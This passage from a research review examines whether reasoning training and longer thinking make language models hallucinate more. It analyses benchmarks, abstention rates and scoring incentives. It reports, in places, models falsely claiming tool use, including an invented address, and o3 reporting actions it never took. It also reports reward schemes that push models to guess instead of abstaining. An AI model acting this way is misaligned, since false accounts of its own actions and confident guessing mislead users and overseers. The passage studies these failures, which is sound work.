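where I(A; M) stands for mutual information, a measure of how far knowing one thing narrows down another. However long the model thinks, its response cannot carry more information about the birthday than training left in the model.

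The researchers turn this ceiling into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely candidates for the answer, then

chance of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday, m is 365. If the model learned nothing about the date in training, I(A; M) is zero and the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose, since blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time, but longer thinking cannot bring the error rate below it.

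An abstention counts as a failure in this formula, so it sets no minimum for false statements. Zhao and colleagues derive a second inequality for those:

wrong share ≥ attempt rate − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For birthdays the model has never seen, the last term is about 12%. If the model attempts 30% of such questions, it must get at least 18% of all such questions wrong, and if it attempts 90%, at least 78%. A model that always answered "I don't know", even after an hour of thinking, would satisfy both inequalities without hallucinating.

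Whether longer thinking makes a model hallucinate more therefore depends on the attempt rate, and the mathematics does not predict an increase. The researchers state that they observed the change in willingness to answer but did not derive it, and they leave its cause to future work.

Despite the bound, thinking can help a model recall facts, because a model may contain a fact and fail to retrieve it. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded. Gekhman and colleagues likewise found that reasoning can produce correct answers that a model would otherwise almost never reach, even to simple questions that don't require working anything out. A few hundred tokens of thinking raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 20% to 41%, but increasing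 that to several thousand added very little, so a short period of thinking seems to be enough to retrieve most of the facts a model can recall.

Longer thinking can reduce wrong answers when the model can look up new information. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini with and without a search tool on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which contains hard research questions with many conditions. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over 10 percentage points.

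With search, the attempt rate rose slightly, from 57.8% to 61.0%, while the error rate per attempt fell from 29% to 13%. A model can answer more questions and make fewer errors as long as it has relevant information to draw on during the extra thinking. PersonQA and SimpleQA, as OpenAI used them for o3, mostly test how a model answers without such information.

### Turning thinking on and turning it up

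In some experiments, by contrast, thinking made models abstain more. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models with and without thinking on 350 short questions. Some were about little-known facts, such as the dimensions of a painting shown in a local gallery or who wrote a rarely cited paper. Others were about things that do not exist, including a mountain and a protein that the researchers had made up.

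GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with thinking than without, especially on the little-known items. The opposite happened with DeepSeek's models, where the thinking version abstained less. Fan and colleagues suggest that effective thinking makes a model more aware of the limits of its knowledge, though they offer this only as a hypothesis. (Their main benchmark measures long answers with citations, a different problem.)

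Zhao and colleagues also compared six models' SimpleQA results with thinking off, or nearly off, to their results with a small amount of thinking. The error rates per attempt below are calculated from their figures.

| Model | Attempt rate, off → on | Wrong share, off → on | Error rate per attempt, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.6% → 56.3% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% → 62.7% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
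| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.7% → 70.5% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.5% → 72.2% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.9% → 33.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.6% → 36.5% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

With thinking enabled, three of the models answered more questions and three answered fewer, so thinking does not consistently increase how often a model answers. The two Qwen models answered far fewer, and the answers they did give were hardly more reliable. GPT-5 answered more questions but got fewer wrong, because thinking let it retrieve facts it had previously missed.

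GPT-5 mini abstained far more often with a little thinking, but a lot of thinking reversed much of that increase. The BAAI FlagEval Team's *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), a separate evaluation, found the same pattern. Researchers in Beijing wrote 39 questions on obscure facts from their own fields, such as how many goals the footballer Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League, and ran almost every model on them four times. GPT-5 mini abstained on 5.1% of the questions at minimal effort, 32.7% at low, 21.2% at medium and 9.0% at high. Between low and high effort, its wrong answers rose from 7.1% to 26.3%, while its right answers rose only from 60.3% to 64.7%.

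So the result for GPT-5.2 does not contradict the finding that longer thinking reduces abstention. Fan and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 without thinking to GPT-5.2 at medium effort, OpenAI's default, and GPT-5 mini also abstains more at medium effort than at minimal. Their short-question comparison did not test whether GPT-5.2 would abstain less at high effort than at medium.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4 are harder to reconcile. *FlagEval Findings Report* found that it abstained on 14.7% of questions with thinking and 7.7% without. On the questions it declined only after thinking, the model usually began its chain of thought by noting that a search might be needed and that it should be careful. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite effect on SimpleQA, where the model abstained on 28% of questions with thinking and 40% without.

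Neither result is firm. The seven-point difference amounts to fewer than three of the 39 questions, and most of the other models in the FlagEval evaluation abstained about equally often with and without thinking. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude different prompts with and without thinking, and only the thinking prompt told it to use its entire budget. A model told to keep thinking may well behave differently from one that can stop at any point.

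### What this says about o3 and o1

The 14 models did not include o3 or o1, but the experiments show that the mechanism behind OpenAI's remark exists. A model can start answering questions it used to decline, and get most of them wrong, without any change in what it knows. Its error rate per attempt then rises too, so o3's higher rate does not by itself show that reasoning training damaged its knowledge.

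The share of additional answers that are right is similar too, at least on SimpleQA. About 22% of o3's net additional answers were right. For GPT-5 mini, the share was 19% between low and high effort in the FlagEval evaluation. Zhao and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest roughly a fifth. Its wrong share rose by 9 points while its F-score, which combines overall accuracy with accuracy per attempt, stayed near 52%, so its share of right answers can have risen by only 2 or 3 points. These estimates come from small differences on different sets of questions, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, o3's results on SimpleQA look much like those of a single model that has thought for longer.

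Longer thinking alone is a poor explanation for o3's results on PersonQA, the test on which hallucinations rose most. o3 answered 12 percentage points more of the questions correctly than o1, and lengthening the thinking of a model that already reasons rarely produced a similar gain on simple factual questions. o3 may have had more information about people, or o1 may have declined many questions it could have answered, perhaps for privacy reasons.

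o3's willingness to answer may also not have come from longer thinking. Grok-3 mini became more cautious with longer thinking and gpt-oss-20b became less cautious, which suggests that the effect depends on how the developer trained the model. In the FlagEval evaluation, o3 answered all 39 questions in all four runs, getting 86% right. The evaluation did not include o1, but o3's failure to abstain even once looks more like a fixed tendency to answer than the result of long deliberation on each question.

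o3's own effort setting offers a way to tell these apart. If o3 at low effort declined about as many PersonQA questions as o1, the length of its thinking would be a good explanation for the extra answers. If it went on answering almost everything however briefly it thought, the willingness would have to come from its training.

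## Whether reasoning training teaches models to answer when unsure

The way training scores answers could by itself make a model answer almost everything. Outcome-based training typically gives a point for a correct final answer and nothing for any other response, so "I don't know" scores the same as a false answer.

### Why guessing pays

The reasoning in OpenAI's birthday example applies to any guess. If only a right answer earns a point, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. In the technical paper behind *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's Adam Kalai and three co-authors prove that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for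 "I don't know".

They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would ask the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% likely to be right gains 0.5 points on average by answering, while one that is 80% likely to be right loses a full point and should abstain. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives the penalty as 2, but its formula makes it 3.)

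The proposal is for tests, but the same arithmetic applies to training rewards. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model answers each question several times. Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose a model gives one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. Under the usual scoring, a right answer gets 1 point and anything else gets 0, so the average is 0.125 and training discourages the abstentions as much as the wrong answers. With a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, the average drops to −3.25. The abstentions still score 0, which is now above the average, so training encourages them.

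If all eight responses score 0, the model learns nothing from the question. Training therefore discourages abstaining only through questions where a guess sometimes succeeds. Any effect on questions the model can't answer correctly must generalize from those.

The argument shows which behaviour scores best, but training may not produce that behaviour. The argument is also not specific to reasoning. OpenAI's paper reproduces an older chart for GPT-4, which had no reasoning training. The probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not disclosed how o3's training scored abstentions, so applying the argument to o3 is an inference.

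### Changing what "I don't know" earns

Most of the experiments use questions that have no answer. Any definite answer to such a question is wrong, so the share of questions a model gets wrong equals the share it tries to answer. If that share rises, the model has become more willing to answer.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open-weight models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0, even though every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. They then tested the models on factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, and on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information.

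After training, all four models refused less often on every test. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, already answered 70% of one set of unanswerable word problems instead of refusing, and after training it answered 92%.

In a second run, the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with versions that OpenAI's o3-mini had rewritten to be unanswerable, for example by deleting a number. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the word problems, up from 8%. It also refused 99% of the unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on mathematics. Two other models improved almost as much, and the smallest improved substantially only when the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, though two models lost 8 and 10 points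 on one test.

This is the best evidence that the scoring matters. Both runs used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, and they differed only in a tenth of the problems and the rewards for them. But the improved models may not have learned to admit ignorance in general. Abstaining on a solvable problem still earned nothing, so training rewarded the models for recognizing questions with no answer, but not for declining questions whose answers they did not know. The questions in SimpleQA and PersonQA all have answers. For answerable questions, Shi and colleagues also checked accuracy only in mathematics, so a model that refused nearly all factual questions would have produced the same 99%.

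### The same model before and after reasoning training

The broadest test of abstention is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025), which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask about a matter of opinion, or concern events after the model's training. The datasets also include answerable questions, to detect models that abstain too often.

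Abstaining here includes asking for clarification or pointing out what is missing. A small language model judged each response and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of questions calling for abstention where the tested model abstains.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including two reasoning models that they compared with the chat models they were built on. DeepSeek R1 Distill was built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention recall was on average 24% lower in the reasoning versions. It was lower even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 got more of the solvable questions right than Qwen did. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information.

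These pairs do not isolate the effect of rewards. R1 Distill learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, R1, with no reinforcement learning of its own. It may have picked up R1's tendency to answer when unsure, or imitating long chains of thought may produce the same tendency regardless of their source.

Tülu 3 offers a cleaner comparison because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. In both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions, abstention recall mostly improved as the model learned from example answers and then from human preferences. The exception was questions that leave out essential context, where recall dropped sharply in the first stage. The last stage, reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions whose fulfilment software can check, lowered abstention recall in both versions.

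When Kirichenko and colleagues used a system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's question) to describe when a model should not answer, both chat and reasoning models abstained more, with no significant rise in needless abstentions. So the models could recognise at least some of these questions but did not act on it by default. The researchers doubt that a prompt can make up for a lack of reasoning about uncertainty.

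### Calls to tools that do not exist

Some models can call programs, known as tools, to do things like look up the weather or search a database. Yin and colleagues wrote questions that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both conditions, the model should say that it lacks the necessary tool.

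Researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools through reinforcement learning, and its rate of hallucinated tool use rose. To check whether the model had simply learned to use tools more, they trained it separately on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that involve no tools. As its math improved, the hallucination rate again rose in both conditions. This result appears only in a graph, so the size of the increase is hard to determine.

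In another experiment, two versions of a model were trained to use tools with the same data, rewards and settings. One called tools directly, and the other had to write out its thinking first.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate with no tools | Hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
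| Trained to think first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is more closely linked to the increase than reinforcement learning in general. But the version that thought first also improved much more on the task during training, by 0.23 compared with 0.06, so it may just have moved further in the direction the reward pushed both versions. It would be fairer to compare the two versions at the same task score.

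Turning on thinking in a single trained model usually had a smaller effect. With no tools available, the hallucination rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B. With an irrelevant tool, it rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for the smaller model and from 46.6% to 50.7% for the larger. Most of the jump to 90% therefore probably came from what the model learned in training.

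Some of these hallucinations are false factual claims. When asked to find a restaurant's address with a tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct falsely reported using the tool and gave a false address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". But the judge, another language model, also counted a response as a hallucination if it only tried to call a missing tool or create one. A failed call contains no claim about the world, and in most software it would just return an error.

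The two tasks also differ because a model can notice that a tool is missing just by using the list in its prompt, but it has to assess its own memory to notice that it does not know a birthday. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reasoning training can make a model continue when it should stop, but much weaker evidence about false recall. The behavior it tests is more like o3's reports of actions it had never taken than o3's errors on PersonQA.

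Explicitly telling the model not to use any tool outside the list reduced the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5% in the no-tools condition. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses reduced it to 55.8%, but the model's score on the tool task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Things that do not exist

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests models on questions about fictitious things, which they must answer from memory alone. Jung and Gonen created more than 60,000 plausible names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones. They discarded any that appeared in a collection of web pages, books and papers containing over 2 trillion tokens, so anything a model asserts about the remaining names is almost certainly made up.

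Six widely used chat models treated the fictitious thing as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The reasoning models, tested on about 1,000 fictitious technical terms, showed a much wider gap.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
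| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 59.0% |

At low effort, gpt-oss-20b accepted only 4% of the terms as real when asked directly, but it named a place of origin for 73% of them. The model seems able to detect an unfamiliar term, yet it usually answers a question worded as if the term is real. Questions in factual tests like SimpleQA are always worded as if their subject is real.

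The table is poor evidence about reasoning training, though. It does not include the models that the reasoning models were trained from, and Gemma 3, a chat model, did worst. Size matters too. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 hallucinated a meaning for 26% of the terms, compared with 51% for the 70-billion-parameter version, and both reasoning models are larger than the chat models in the table.

Jung and Gonen also report that a larger reasoning budget did not raise the hallucination rate. For gpt-oss-20b, every rate was lower at medium effort than at low. But Zhao and colleagues had found that more effort raised the same model's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA by 25 percentage points. In Jung and Gonen's test, the model often ran out of tokens at medium effort before it answered, and they scored only finished answers. It finished just 25% of the questions about where a term originated,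 compared with nearly all of them at low effort. Its medium-effort hallucination rate across all of those questions could be anywhere from 11% to 86%, depending on how it would have answered the rest.

There were eight such comparisons, four for terms and four for named things such as festivals and elections. The fall in the hallucination rate is certain in only one, the meaning of terms, where the rate would have dropped from 55% to at most 53% even if every unfinished answer had been a hallucination. The finding therefore does not overturn the SimpleQA result.

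PhantomBench helps connect unanswerable questions with the obscure but answerable ones in SimpleQA. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, the rate at which models abstained on fictitious things correlated at 0.76 with their abstention rate on real but rare things, and at only 0.32 with their rate on common ones. A model that confidently describes things that do not exist will probably also guess about real things it barely knows.

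### The case against blaming reasoning

A 2025 blog post, *Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, accepts that OpenAI's newer models answer more questions and make more errors, but argues that reasoning is "probably not" the cause. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, also came to refuse less and hallucinate more. GPT-4.5, which has no reasoning training either, declined fewer questions but hallucinated less. The post suggests that OpenAI changed something else in its training, and that this change did not affect GPT-4.5. It adds that the latest models from Google and Anthropic decline more often, so the problem may be specific to OpenAI.

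The PersonQA figures support part of this. OpenAI published the results for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.5 together in February 2025, and those for o3 in its April system card. The last three columns are based on the assumption that the hallucination rate is a share of all questions.

| Model | Reasoning training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of attempts | Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly |
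|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 28% | 52% | 20% | 65% | 72% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% | 86% |
| o1 | Yes | 55% | 20% | 25% | 27% | 44% |
| o3 | Yes | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |

Models without reasoning training also answer when they should abstain. GPT-4o gave a false answer to 72% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, a far higher share than o1. For GPT-4.5, the share was 86%, slightly higher than for o3. GPT-4.5 still had a low overall hallucination rate because it answered 78% of the questions correctly, which left few on which it could guess.

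OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with both new techniques and methods similar to those it used for GPT-4o, which undermines the idea that GPT-4.5 avoided some harmful step in training. OpenAI also called it its largest and most knowledgeable model, and greater knowledge is enough to explain why it made fewer errors than GPT-4o.

GPT-4o is not a counterexample to the incentive argument either, because that argument applies to any training aimed at tests that give no credit for abstaining. The blog post shows that reasoning training is not the only cause of guessing, but the experiments on Qwen and Tülu indicate that it can be one cause.

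Those experiments and the tool experiments carry more weight because they start from one model and change only its training. R1 Distill and s1.1 are comparable to their chat versions, but neither learned solely from a simple reward for correct answers. PhantomBench and the PersonQA table compare separately built models. o1 and o3 also belong in this group because OpenAI has not disclosed whether they share a pretrained model or how else their training differed.

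However, o1 and o3 both had reasoning training, and o1 was the most cautious of the four models on PersonQA. The presence of reasoning training therefore cannot explain why o3 answered so many more questions than o1. The difference might come from o3 having more of that training or a different reward for abstaining.

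## Counting claims in long answers

In a long answer, such as a biography or a summary of a medical guideline, a model can make more claims just by writing more. It can also leave out an uncertain detail without writing "I don't know". Long answers therefore often contain no visible abstentions, so researchers count claims instead.

### Scoring a long answer

In most methods, a language model splits the answer into separate claims, a program searches the web for evidence about each one, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The error rate per claim is the share of checked claims that fail.

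The error rate depends on how finely the first model splits the answer. For example, a sentence might say that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics in 1903 and another in chemistry in 1912. The second date should be 1911. If the model treats the sentence as one claim, the error rate is 100%. If it treats each prize as a separate claim, the rate is 50%, and if it also separates the dates from the prizes, the rate is 25%. Error rates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies split answers in the same way.

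Methods also differ in which statements they count. VeriScore, a program that automates this scoring, extracts only statements that a search could verify. Fan and colleagues' benchmark, HalluHard, prompts models to cite a source for every factual claim and extracts only the claims that have one. HalluHard therefore checks fewer claims from a model that cites less, even if the model makes just as many.

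The search can miss evidence. A common program called SAFE runs five searches for each claim but reads only the snippets that the search engine returns. It may reject a true claim if the supporting passage is in a table or a footnote, and it may accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues built a judge that opens the cited web pages and PDFs and keeps searching, up to five times, until it has enough evidence. To test it, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from 10 answers. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new judge's verdicts matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE's.

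An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, because a search may find no evidence for a true claim about an obscure subject. HalluHard is stricter and counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, even if the claim is true. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists but doesn't support the claim, because the test requires answers that don't change over time.

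### From errors per claim to errors per answer

If an answer contains n claims and each has a probability e of being false, then on average

false claims per answer = n × e

Some studies report a different measure, the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. An answer avoids this only if all n of its claims are true. If errors are independent of one another, that happens with probability (1 − e)^n, so

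chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − e)^n

If a model gets 5% of its claims wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty claims has a 64% chance. A model that gets only 3% wrong but makes twenty claims has a 46% chance, which is still worse than the first model's ten-claim answer. To go from ten claims to twenty and keep the chance of an error at 40%, the first model would have to cut its error rate per claim roughly in half, to 2.5%.

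Errors in real answers are unlikely to be independent. If a model writing a biography confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography will be wrong. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer answers. If each answer makes ten claims and 5% of all claims are false, the share of answers with an error could range from 5%, if every claim in a bad answer were false, to 50%, if no answer had more than one error. The average number of false claims per answer is 0.5 in either case.

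### o3's answers to ordinary requests

OpenAI published figures of this kind for o3 when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It collected answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing turned on, and had a language model with web access mark minor and major errors. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the average number of correct claims per answer. If 87.3% of o3's claims were correct and an average answer had 7.7 correct claims, it had about 8.8 claims in total.

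| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | All claims per answer (estimated) | Incorrect claims per answer (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 0.3 |

o3 and GPT-4o differ in just the way that "more claims" would predict. Their error rates per claim are almost the same, but o3's answers contained about 13% more claims, and slightly more of them had a major error. Length alone is enough to explain that. If major errors are independent, GPT-4o's 20.6% corresponds to a major error in 2.9% of its claims. At that rate, 22.9% of answers as long as o3's would contain one, compared with the 22.0% that OpenAI found.

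This is the most direct support for OpenAI's explanation in long answers, but it is limited. The comparison is with GPT-4o because OpenAI's chart does not include o1. The chart also has no margins of error, so the difference of 1.4 percentage points could be chance. With browsing on, many claims will have come from web pages, whereas PersonQA tested what o3 could remember.

The grader adds some uncertainty. People who checked its verdicts agreed with 75% of them, and OpenAI reports that when they disagreed, the grader tended to correctly find more errors. But the grader marked at most 13% of any model's claims as incorrect, so if people had checked a typical mix of claims, nearly half of the disputed ones would have been claims that the grader accepted and the people rejected. The check may instead have used a sample with more errors than usual, in which case the 75% can't be used to calculate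 a margin of error for the table.

gpt-5-thinking's answers contained fewer incorrect claims than o3's mostly because a smaller share of its claims were wrong. It also made somewhat fewer claims, but at o3's error rate its answers would still have contained about 0.96 incorrect claims each, instead of about 0.34. Shorter answers matter more for gpt-5-main, the successor to GPT-4o. Its error rate per claim was 26% lower than GPT-4o's, but because it also made fewer claims, its answers contained about 38% fewer incorrect claims.

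OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5's responses with thinking are about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. This per-answer figure matches the 78% reduction in responses with a major error, so it appears to exclude minor errors. Counting both major and minor errors, GPT-5's share of incorrect claims was 65% lower than o3's.

OpenAI also tested the models on two public sets of prompts, LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of objects and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies of notable people. To grade the answers, o3 listed the claims in each one, checked them in batches of ten with a browsing tool, and marked each claim true, false or unsure. gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with and without browsing. *GPT-5 Benchmark Scores*, by the machine learning software company Weights & Biases, gives gpt-5-thinking error rates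 of 0.7% and 0.8% on the two parts of LongFact, compared with 4.5% and 5.1% for o3. On FActScore, the rates are 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking and 5.7% for o3. If o3 missed some of its own mistakes when grading, the true gap would be wider.

The same two models have much closer error rates on SimpleQA. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking got 40% of the questions wrong and o3 got 46% wrong. A model must supply a specific fact for each SimpleQA question, but it can choose which facts to include in a biography, so one that judges its own knowledge well can stick to facts it knows. The two results are consistent with GPT-5 having improved more at choosing what to include than at remembering obscure facts, but they do not prove it.

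### More effort in HalluHard

HalluHard includes tests of one model at several levels of reasoning effort, like those of Zhao and colleagues but with long answers.

The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and programming. One legal question is whether a court should admit testimony that a defendant had planned to visit his mother a thousand miles away. After the model answers, a second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming and checked at most five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject.

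Error rates on HalluHard are very high, partly because models without web search have to cite sources from memory. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 84.0% of its claims about research without web search and 29.6% with it. For programming, HalluHard measures the share of replies with any invented package or function, rather than the share of false claims, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the reply. The benchmark's overall average therefore mixes errors per claim with errors per reply.

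For legal cases, they varied the reasoning effort of two models. The last column multiplies the number of claims by the error rate.

| Model | Effort | Claims extracted | Error rate per claim | Hallucinated claims (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| Opus 4.5 | Medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| Opus 4.5 | High | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
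| GPT-5.2 | Low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |

At high effort, Opus 4.5 made 23% more claims than at low effort and about 19% more hallucinated ones. Its reliability per claim was about the same at every effort level, so the extra claims explain the extra hallucinations.

On the benchmark's website, Fan and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning can increase the risk of hallucination by producing longer responses with more claims. Their table gives error rates, which cannot show this effect because they are divided by the number of claims. The effect appears only in the number of hallucinated claims, which they do not report.

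GPT-5.2 made 17% more claims at high effort than with no thinking, but about 35% fewer of the sampled claims were hallucinations. Most of the improvement came from turning thinking on at all. Medium effort was worse than low, so thinking longer did not steadily reduce hallucinations.

The improvement may also be specific to law. With thinking at medium effort, GPT-5.2's error rate fell from 79.4% to 75.3% on research questions but rose from 72.7% to 74.0% on medical guidelines. DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate on legal cases hardly changed, at 55.7% with thinking and 56.4% without.

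Because HalluHard checks at most five claims per reply, the table understates how much longer the answers became. Suppose an average answer grew from 4 claims to 12, with an error rate of 45%. False claims would triple, from 1.8 to 5.4, but the sample would grow only from 4 claims to 5, and the false claims in it only from 1.8 to about 2.3. At high effort, Opus 4.5 fell only 46 claims short of the 1,500 limit, so at least 254 of its 300 replies must have contained five or more claims, and some may have contained far more. The number of different sources it cited rose by 46%, while the number of claims in the sample rose by 23%. The number of claims in its full answers may well have grown by more than 23%, though it could also have cited more sources for the same number of claims.

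The same limit makes GPT-5.2's result less certain than it looks. Its error rate at high effort was 55% of its rate without thinking. But if its full answers at high effort contained more than about 1.8 times as many claims as its answers without thinking, they contained more hallucinated claims in total.

Fan and colleagues are only partly right that checking a fixed number of claims stops a model from improving its score by writing less, and so makes the comparison fair. A fixed sample makes error rates equally precise for long and short answers, but the claims can still differ in difficulty. A model that writes five safe statements will score better than one that adds forty riskier ones, since the judge draws the second model's five claims from all forty-five.

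### Reasoning models and the models they resemble

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning model QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, with Qwen 2.5 32B, an ordinary chat model of the same size, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They used six sets of prompts that call for long answers, including LongFact and 183 requests for a biography. They counted every claim they could extract from the answers, which they scored with VeriScore.

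Both reasoning models had lower precision (the share of claims that the evidence supports) on all six sets. On average, R1's error rate per claim was 10 percentage points higher than V3's, and QwQ's was 13 points higher than Qwen's.

Chen and colleagues describe R1's answers as less detailed than V3's, but they measure detail by the number of supported claims in an answer. Adding false claims would not make an answer more detailed by this measure, so R1 could still make more claims than V3. Dividing the number of supported claims by the precision gives a rough estimate of the total number of claims in an answer.

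| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | All claims per answer (estimated) | Unsupported claims per answer (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 43 | 21 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 71 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 56 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 60 | 33 |

These estimates are too high because they use the average of each answer's precision instead of the precision of all the claims together. Chen and colleagues report both supported and unsupported claims for another model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its answers contained 45.6 claims on average, but the division gives 52, about 15% too many. For versions of the model that they trained further, the overestimate is mostly around 7%.

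An error of that size can't explain the difference between QwQ and Qwen. QwQ made roughly two-thirds more claims, and only about a fifth of the net additional claims had support, compared with half of Qwen's claims. On the biographies, the task closest to PersonQA, almost all of the additional claims were unsupported. QwQ made 10.7 supported claims per answer, compared with Qwen's 10.1, and its precision was 15.5%, compared with Qwen's 26.5%.

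About two-thirds of the increase in unsupported claims comes from making more claims and one-third from a higher error rate per claim, if we use the average of the two models as weights. As with short questions, the higher error rate may be a selection effect. A writer who adds thirty facts to a biography will use the well-known ones first, and the later ones will be harder to get right. The later facts will also be harder to find in search snippets, so VeriScore may reject some that are true.

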